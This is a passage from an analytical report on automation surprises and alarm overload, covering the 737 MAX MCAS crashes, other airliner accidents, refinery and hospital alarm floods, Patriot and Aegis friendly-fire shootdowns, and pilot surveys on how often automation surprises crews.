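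This reversal probably made it harder for the captain to understand what was happening, but it does not explain how the stall began. The BEA judged that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning first stopped. The pilots had lost most of their time margin in the first minute, when the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and slowed. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right one for 61 seconds at most.

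Designers had classed a complete loss of airspeed information as a "major" failure, a category well below "catastrophic". They expected pilots to stabilise the aircraft, diagnose the problem quickly and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support these assumptions, because a crew that loses control of the flight path at the start may also lose the ability to diagnose the fault.

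### MCAS and the Lion Air crash

Boeing relied on similar assumptions for MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold.

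According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle of attack was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. A false high reading could therefore trigger it repeatedly.

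The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. All 189 people aboard died. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the KNKT, published its final report a year later.

The false reading caused several problems before MCAS activated. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, so the captain's readings differed from the first officer's, and messages alerted the crew to the difference. A light also indicated a fault in the system that gives the controls their feel. No message reported that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended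 this alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

About a minute after takeoff, the captain asked the first officer to carry out the steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to memorize. The first officer did not do so, had trouble finding the checklist, and began reading it 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the first request. One step required the crew to compare airspeeds while the aircraft was stable and in trim, a condition MCAS prevented. An air traffic controller gave the crew eight heading instructions during the flight. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, so the controller did not give them priority.

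MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain countered it each time with the trim switches. He then asked the first officer to take over, apparently without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The KNKT could not establish why. The captain may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to explain, or may have assumed the first officer would notice.

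Six seconds after the first officer took control, MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the trim setting from 5.4 units to 3.4. He trimmed back for one second, which recovered only 0.1 units. Further activations lowered the setting to 0.3, and he had to pull on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. The flight data recording ended one minute after he took over.

Woods and Sarter had warned of a "bumpy transfer of control", in which automation silently compensates for a growing problem until a person has to take over unprepared. On the Lion Air flight, the captain, rather than automation, was compensating. His corrections kept the aircraft level but hid from the first officer how much effort that took.

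### The crew that recovered

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before, with the same faulty sensor. The column shook throughout the flight, the same disagreement messages appeared, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. This crew stopped it by using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then trimmed the aircraft by hand with a wheel. The captain briefly switched the motor back on, but disconnected it again when the problem returned.

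The comparison is unusually close because the aircraft and the fault were the same. Even the successful crew needed about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and experienced 12 MCAS activations before finding the solution, according to the KNKT. An engineer had told their captain about the sensor replacement before departure, and the captain soon worked out that his own instruments were wrong. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, also warned that the aircraft was diving. Skill may well have contributed, but these flights cannot separate its effect from the advantages of extra information and a third pilot.

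The successful crew also left the next crew poorly prepared. They flew on to Jakarta for about an hour and a half with the column shaking, a decision the KNKT called highly unusual. After landing, the captain reported the disagreement messages and the control-feel light, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches. A mechanic tested and cleaned other components, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the faulty sensor still in place.

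### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. According to the NTSB's account, which is based on the preliminary investigation, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's column began to shake. Speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution alert came on.

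The crew identified the cutout switches much sooner than the crew that had recovered. They discussed the switches after the second MCAS activation, and the recorder data suggest that they moved them. But the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. Two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact suggest that the trim motor was connected again. MCAS activated five seconds after those inputs, and the aircraft pitched down.

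After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an order in which it stressed the use of these switches and told pilots to leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian flight shows why a correct diagnosis may not be enough. Disconnecting the motor stopped further MCAS commands but did not undo the earlier ones. The pilots had shortened detection and diagnosis, but they still had to return the stabiliser to a workable position, which was slow and physically demanding.

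### What Boeing's simulator test left out

Before certification, Boeing tested how pilots would handle MCAS activating when it should not. In an engineering simulator, the stabiliser moved at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would produce. Pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the column become heavier and watch the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor as the cause, so the column did not shake and no messages about speed or altitude appeared. The test therefore did not show whether pilots would recognise the unwanted trim among those alerts.

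The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used in assessing the hazard, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls.
- Doing so would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any increased control forces.
- They would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

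On this basis, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or increase workload but should be improbable. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match these assumptions on any of the three flights, including the one that landed safely, whose crew countered MCAS many times before using the switches.

One reason may be that MCAS did not look like the failure pilots had trained for. In a typical "runaway stabiliser", the stabiliser moves continuously. MCAS moved it for a few seconds and stopped when the pilot trimmed, so each correction seemed to work. The KNKT also noted that the shaking column could have drowned out the sound of the turning trim wheel. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS.

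The rating affected the design because it determined how reliable the inputs had to be. According to the KNKT, a "major" failure could have a probability of up to one in 100,000, whereas a "hazardous" failure, the next category up, had to be rarer than one in 10 million. That stricter limit generally requires two sensors. The investigators made a rough estimate of the actual rate at the time of the Lion Air crash:

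*250 aircraft × 2,000 flight hours × 2 sensors = 1,000,000 sensor-hours*

One failure in a million hours would comfortably meet the "major" limit but would be ten times too frequent for the "hazardous" one. A single failure is a weak basis for estimating a rate, and the KNKT noted that the same sensor had failed less often on other aircraft. Still, the calculation shows how an assumption about pilots could allow a design that depended on one sensor.

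During development, Boeing also increased the maximum amount MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Since the stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment after expanding the system and kept the rating at "major".

Sumwalt (2019), the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that the pilots were uncertain how to prioritise the alerts. That is plausible, but it goes slightly further than the agency's written report, which says that the alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure immediately. Recorder data are stronger evidence of the delay than of the uncertainty behind it.

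### Automatic throttles that stopped protecting speed

In two other accidents, crews relied on an automatic throttle that was no longer maintaining their speed. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. Its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle used that reading and reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

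The crew had joined the approach path from above, which required little thrust, so idle power did not look wrong at first. The autopilot, using the other altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the path as the speed fell. When the stall warning came, the first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the automatic throttle was still engaged and moved them back to idle. The mode annunciator had shown the change of throttle mode, but the pilots did not act on it.

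On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. No sensor had failed. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode that started a climb towards a previously set altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode. It no longer controlled speed in this mode, but he expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow.

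US investigators attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the descent and failure to monitor speed, and listed the complexity of the automatic systems as a contributing factor. The Amsterdam crew had not commanded the mode change they faced, whereas the San Francisco pilot triggered the mode himself without knowing what it would do. In both cases, the missing protection became obvious only as the aircraft slowed near the ground, when little time remained to respond.

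### Qantas 32

A crew can land safely despite a large number of failure messages. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring and damaged several systems, and the cockpit display showed dozens of messages. The crew kept the aircraft in a holding pattern and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures for those messages before landing at Singapore. None of the 469 people aboard was hurt.

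Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. The Qantas crew had far more messages, but their aircraft remained controllable and they had time to work through them. Five pilots were in the cockpit, so some could handle the messages while others flew and checked the work. The outcome fits the idea that overload depends on how much work arrives in the time available, although it is impossible to tell from one flight how much the extra pilots, their skill or the pattern of damage contributed.

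### Misuse or a breakdown of coordination

The cause of accidents like these has long been disputed. Woods and Sarter write that designers who see evidence of trouble between crews and automation often respond that the system "performed as designed" and that the pilots behaved erratically. They quote La Burthe's 1997 statement that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to "crashes of trouble free aircraft".

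The argument has some support. On Air France 447, the engines and control surfaces responded normally to the pilots' inputs, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed required little more than setting suitable pitch and thrust. The 737 MAX had problems, but one crew stopped MCAS with switches that were already in the cockpit. On Asiana 214, the automatic throttle worked as designed.

Woods and Sarter attribute these accidents to breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than to the failure of one or the other. Each accident has several contributing factors, all necessary but none sufficient alone. They argue that shifting blame from the pilot to the designer or manager makes no progress, because it still doesn't explain what led that person to act as they did. They cite estimates that human performance contributes to 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, and regard the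 figure as a reason to study the conditions behind the errors.

Much of the disagreement is about what the evidence has to show. A single successful crew shows that recovery was possible, but a design is safe only if ordinary crews recover reliably. The BEA concluded that the design of the stall warning, combined with airline pilots' stall training, did not reliably produce the expected response.

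The coordination account fits almost any accident involving a person and a computer, so it does not identify which contributor matters most. It also understates the problem with MCAS, which could repeatedly move a powerful control surface because of a single faulty sensor. The KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes address the false command directly and rely much less on the crew to diagnose it.

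Official reports often avoid ranking causes. The KNKT report on Lion Air 610 contains 89 findings and names no single cause (Bellamy, 2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counted nine contributing factors but still read the report as treating Boeing as the catalyst. Such lists discourage blaming a single cause, but readers must decide for themselves how much each factor mattered.

### Hindsight and selection

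Readers of the Air France timeline already know that ice had probably blocked the probes and that the aircraft was about to stall. The pilots had to work this out from changing displays, in the dark, while trying to control the aircraft. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. It makes the decisive clue look obvious and the irrelevant ones easy to ignore.

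Woods and Sarter suggest that typical comments from reviewers, such as "How could they have missed X", can help identify a "going sour" accident. But if knowing the outcome makes clues look obvious, reviewers may say the same about many other accidents, so these comments would not distinguish "going sour" accidents well. Woods and Sarter also point out that a long sequence of events always contains many places where a small change would have prevented the crash. Finding one does not show that it was the most important, and it can lead to a narrow fix such as another checklist item.

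The BEA tried to reconstruct the pilots' point of view and set up a human-factors group that included pilots, a cognitive scientist and a doctor. The recorder stored the speeds from the left display and the standby instrument, but not from the right display, which the pilot flying was using. The BEA therefore qualified many of its statements about his reasoning with "may".

Accident reports are also subject to selection bias. Investigators mostly study flights that end badly, so their reports cannot show how often the same behaviour ends well. Suppose 100 crews lose their airspeed readings and 90 of them omit the recommended procedure. If one of those 90 crashes, the accident report will correctly record the omission, but the other 89 crews also omitted the procedure and landed. To know whether the omission raised the risk, investigators would also need to know what happened to the ten crews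 who followed the procedure, and ten flights would be too few to detect a rare danger.

In its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA also examined earlier losses of airspeed in cruise. Those crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant, but they had stayed close to their flight paths. The comparison suggests that omitting the manoeuvre and doubting the warning were common reactions, and that the sustained climb set Air France 447 apart. It also weakens the claim that the Air France 447 pilots were unusually poor at recognising the problem.

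Investigators rarely examine successful recoveries as closely as crashes. They examined the earlier Lion Air flight closely because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. If the mechanic in Jakarta had found the faulty sensor, the only record of the earlier flight's problems might have been a captain's note about two disagreement messages and a warning light.

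## Accident inquiries and alarm records outside aviation

While crash investigators mostly study flights that ended badly, control rooms and hospitals also log alarms on ordinary days, so researchers can count how many alarms reach an operator and how many needed a response. Few comparable counts exist for air defence, but military inquiries into attacks on friendly aircraft describe crews who had a few minutes at most to check a computer's output before firing.

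### Alarm floods in control rooms

An explosion at the Texaco oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed several parts of the plant about five hours earlier, and the operators had been trying to stabilize the plant since. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare that burned off waste gas. The flare system filled with liquid, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire.

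In the last 11 minutes before the accident, two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, according to the investigation report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. Even if the operators had divided them equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm, so a backlog was unavoidable unless they ignored most of them. The priority labels were little help in choosing, because 87 per cent of the system's 2,040 alarms were labelled "high".

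The operators did not see that the vessel had no working outlet. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists control panel graphics that gave no proper overview of the process, an excessive number of alarms, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. With an overview, they could more easily have compared what entered the vessel with what left it, and so discovered that the valve reading was wrong. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to look, but would not have corrected the reading.

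The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, also combined a misleading indicator with too many alarms. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. A panel light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them later fell more than two hours behind.

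### What the alarm limits rest on

Engineers now commonly judge alarm systems against two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their main benchmarks apply to the alarms that reach one operator:

| Alarm rate | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 minutes, as a long-term average | Very likely to be acceptable (both documents) |
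| 2 in 10 minutes, as a long-term average | About the most an operator can manage (ISA-18.2) |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood (ISA-18.2) |
| More than 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Excessive, and likely to make operators stop using the alarm system (EEMUA 191) |

At Milford Haven, each operator's share came to about 125 alarms in ten minutes.

The limits look more exact than the evidence behind them. They draw on practitioners' judgement, plant visits and operator surveys, notably those that Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) reported to the HSE in *The Management of Alarm Systems*. They do not come from an experiment in which performance collapsed at the eleventh alarm. The right number also depends on how much work each alarm requires, since one may need a button press and another ten minutes of diagnosis. The documents set separate limits for bursts because averages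 can mislead. A plant that produces 144 alarms a day meets the long-term target of an average of one every ten minutes even if all 144 arrive within 15 minutes.

### Bedside alarms

Hospital monitors can exceed these rates without any emergency. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes, and a nurse often looks after more than one bed. Trained nurses examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 89 per cent false.

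"Alarm fatigue" is the usual name for the slower or weaker response that may follow frequent alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for it in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours and classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87 per cent of clinical alarms were not actionable, and on the ward 99 per cent were not. Nurses responded more slowly when a patient had produced more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

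That pattern fits alarm fatigue but does not prove it. A nurse may respond slowly because other patients need attention, or because the nurse knows that this child sets off the monitor by wriggling. Bonafide and colleagues called for studies that also measure workload. When 99 alarms in 100 need no action, responding slowly to most of them is a reasonable use of a nurse's time, but it is dangerous because the one that does need action sounds like the rest.

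Software that predicts illness can add to the load. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records systems, on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 2,552 of them. At a commonly used setting, the model's score was high enough for an alert in 6,971 stays, but it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The share of alerts that were right follows from these figures:

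*(2,552 − 1,709) ÷ 6,971 = 843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12 per cent*

Staff using Epic's sepsis model would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model raised no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues evaluated the model's predictions but not how staff reacted to them, so their study shows how much work the alerts would create but not whether they caused fatigue. Epic has since revised the model.

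### How Patriot classified a friendly aircraft

In air defence, a single false alarm can be fatal. Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that the inherited logic suited Safeguard because few objects there could be confused with a warhead, but does not suit the crowded lower airspace where Patriot operates. The logic also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

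Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer classified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which automatically answers a coded radio query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

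An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented this. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the pilots could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the other traffic in the area.

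The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew followed the rules for self-defence. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. A minute is the better estimate because the RAF inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and US witnesses, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

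### An order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby so it could not fire. Days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

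The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a shot. In automatic mode, however, the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure. The missile flew towards the false track, found nothing there, and locked its seeker on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

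This was a mode error, since the same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. Putting the launchers on standby gave the crews time to think, but it turned a routine preparatory order into a command to fire. Rushby found a similar problem when he tried to repair an autopilot on paper and a sensible precaution created a new surprise.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias because he believed the launch crew never knew for certain that the missile was heading for an F/A-18. His account of the officer's intention is the most detailed published, but outsiders cannot check it against the classified inquiry reports.

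### What the inquiries concluded about supervision

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information for a battery to know what was flying around it. Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war with nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

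Trust in Patriot was misplaced even though its errors were rare. It shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights, but US units fired in only 11 engagements, so the two errors made up 18 per cent of them. On this record, a crew that had watched the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly could still have faced a nearly one in five chance that a given engagement was a mistake. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, but the reasoning holds wherever real targets are much rarer than harmless traffic.

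Hawley found that the Army had repeatedly seen errors in classifying aircraft and missiles during operational tests but never included this information in training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Boeing had more reason to believe its assumptions about pilots and MCAS because it had run a simulator test, although an incomplete one.

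The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills". Crews became fluent in routines but learned little about when the computer was likely to be wrong. The Army had in effect taught them to trust it, whereas researchers who study complacency usually describe trust that grows unnoticed through uneventful experience. That makes it harder to treat the two shootdowns as lapses of individual vigilance, which was how the commander of the Army's air defence centre first framed the problem when he asked how crews could be vigilant at the proper time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

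The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. Hawley supports closer supervision but doubts it can be made reliable. In his experience, people are very poor at staying vigilant for long periods and at maintaining the broad situation awareness they need to intervene well. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job, and he warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

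Later experience supports Hawley's caution. The Army changed its training to teach crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not lengthen it much. In a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, crews still shot down friendly aircraft in the exercise too often, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, which Hawley considers impractical against ballistic missiles because they leave too little time to ask permission. He is not a neutral witness, having warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the Defense Science Board and the British and American boards of inquiry also criticised how the Army had prepared its crews.

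### The Vincennes and the missing descent

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft automatically. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. *Machine Failing* reports that the Navy's inquiry found Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing. The crew nevertheless reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

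Investigators for the Navy and Congress emphasised stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread or ignore conflicting evidence. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built the system, had argued unsuccessfully for such a display in the 1970s.

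The computer may also have led the crew to the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes was tracking the airliner as 4474, while USS Sides, a ship operating with it, had entered the same aircraft as 4131. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have received an accurate report of the Navy aircraft's descent instead of information about the airliner.

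The reassignment is possible but unproven. If it happened, several people could have reported a descent without any bias or panic. If it did not, somebody misread the airliner's own data, perhaps by mistaking its shrinking distance for a falling altitude, and stress and expectation become more important. Expectation could have contributed even if the crew had the wrong track, since a crew already sure of an attack has less reason to check a report that confirms it. *Machine Failing* leans towards the interface explanation, which suits its thesis that many military accidents begin with how armed forces buy software.

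### The Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was helping to defend a carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook two returning friendly F/A-18s for cruise missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected in time.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF system kept failing, but the people on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also deteriorated, and a helicopter landing on the ship had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before they fired. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing at the time and that its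 members did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that almost five minutes passed after the first report that something was wrong without an order to stop firing.

In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy attributed the error to a lack of integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators held the captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given all the information available, but they also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Poor crew performance alone cannot explain the shootdown. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and the Navy has since spent more than $55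 million correcting faults in Aegis.

### Too many alerts and too little feedback

The pilots at Strasbourg and Amsterdam received too little feedback about what their automation was doing, whereas refinery operators and nurses more often receive too many alerts. The two problems can occur together. At Milford Haven and Three Mile Island, a misleading valve indication led to the flood of alarms, and the Air France 447 crew received a series of messages but none about unreliable airspeed.

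The obvious remedies, adding alarms and removing them, conflict. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which makes sense for a rare and dangerous fault. Applying the same reasoning to every irregular heartbeat and loose sensor produces 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Removing alarms relieves an overloaded operator but does not help with failures that trigger no alarm.

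Pilots can also feel an aircraft pitch or see it drift off course, and a nurse can walk over and look at the patient. Many other people who supervise automated systems lack such direct evidence. A refinery operator cannot feel a vessel filling, and the Patriot crew could not see the Tornado in the dark at nearly 18,000 feet. When the display is the only evidence, a wrong reading may go unchallenged until it has caused harm.

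Delay also had different consequences in the two cases. On Air France 447, every second of confusion used up height or speed that the crew needed. The Patriot crew would probably have avoided killing two allies by waiting a little longer, but they could not have known that, and if the missile had been real, the same delay might have killed them.

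## Surveys, incident reports and observation of routine work

Accident investigators never see most automation surprises, because the crew corrects the problem. To study these events, researchers have questioned pilots, read the reports that pilots file voluntarily, and sat in cockpits on ordinary flights. These methods cover far more events than accident reports do. But pilots can describe only what they noticed and remembered, and an observer cannot see what a pilot expected.

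### How often surprise happens

For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year. Less than 10 per cent of these surprises led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong speed, altitude or course, and only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year, so three surprises a year is roughly one per 110 flights. If a tenth of surprises disturb the flight, a pilot will have such an event about once every three years. That is consistent with de Boer and Hurts's estimate that each pilot has an event serious enough to report once every one to three years.

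Their definition included very mild events. They asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot explained that if the crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft can turn back towards the start of the procedure. The pilot understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second, so even a correct mental model does not always prevent surprise.

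Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex autopilot modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts attributed surprise to the complexity of the system and its interface rather than to cognitive errors. The link with long duty periods fits that conclusion less well, since it may reflect tiredness.

The estimate of three a year depends on volunteers' memories. Pilots with a memorable event to report may have been more willing to take part, which would raise the figure, but people also forget harmless events, which would lower it. The true rate could easily be double or half the estimate.

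### Using the survey to compare two models

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare the complacency model, in which surprise results from overtrust and reduced checking, with the sensemaking model, in which it results from a mistaken understanding of events. They concluded that the answers about trust, detection and cause fitted the sensemaking model.

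After their latest surprise, 106 of 180 pilots (59 per cent) reported no change in their trust in the automation. Another 57 reported a small loss of trust, and 17 reported a larger loss, with scores in the upper half of the scale. De Boer and Dekker took this as evidence against the complacency model, in which even one failure may reduce trust considerably. But many surprises do not involve a failure, and a pilot who knows that the aircraft turned back because of a programming rule has no reason to trust the automation less. A better test would include only cases in which the pilot had relied on the automation and it had failed.

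Of the 176 pilots who answered the question about detection, 89 per cent had noticed the surprise themselves. Another 7 per cent learned of it from an alert and 5 per cent from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that complacent pilots would depend more on alerts and colleagues.

However, pilots cannot report an unexpected event that nobody noticed. Suppose that automation does something unexpected 100 times. Pilots notice 50 of these events themselves, learn of six from alerts or colleagues, and never learn of the other 44. In a survey, they would report noticing 89 per cent of the events they knew about themselves (50 of 56), although they had noticed only half of all the events without help.

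The 5 per cent figure is also odd for a two-pilot cockpit. When one pilot spots a problem and points it out, the other should answer that a colleague discovered it. A representative group of pilots should therefore credit colleagues about as often as themselves, unless both pilots usually notice at the same time. Pilots may remember the surprises they caught better than the ones they missed, or give themselves too much credit. De Boer and Dekker called a self-serving bias of this kind "slightly far-fetched", but the imbalance is a reason to take it seriously.

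The survey also asked what had caused the latest surprise. Pilots could choose several causes, and they gave 315 reasons for 180 events. De Boer and Dekker reported overtrust and loss of situation awareness as shares of the 315 reasons, but the other percentages appear to be shares of the 180 events. The 63 per cent for system malfunction must be, because 63 per cent of 315 would be more mentions than there were events. On a common basis, the ranking changes:

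| Cause | Published figure | Share of the 180 events |
|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | 24% |
| Overtrust or complacency | 12% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | 19% |
| Loss of situation awareness | 8% | 14% |

Pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the reverse of what de Boer and Dekker concluded. The 21 per cent figure for overtrust may be too low, because people do not necessarily recognise their own complacency. But when asked about surprises in general, the pilots rated lack of knowledge as a slightly more frequent factor than overtrust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

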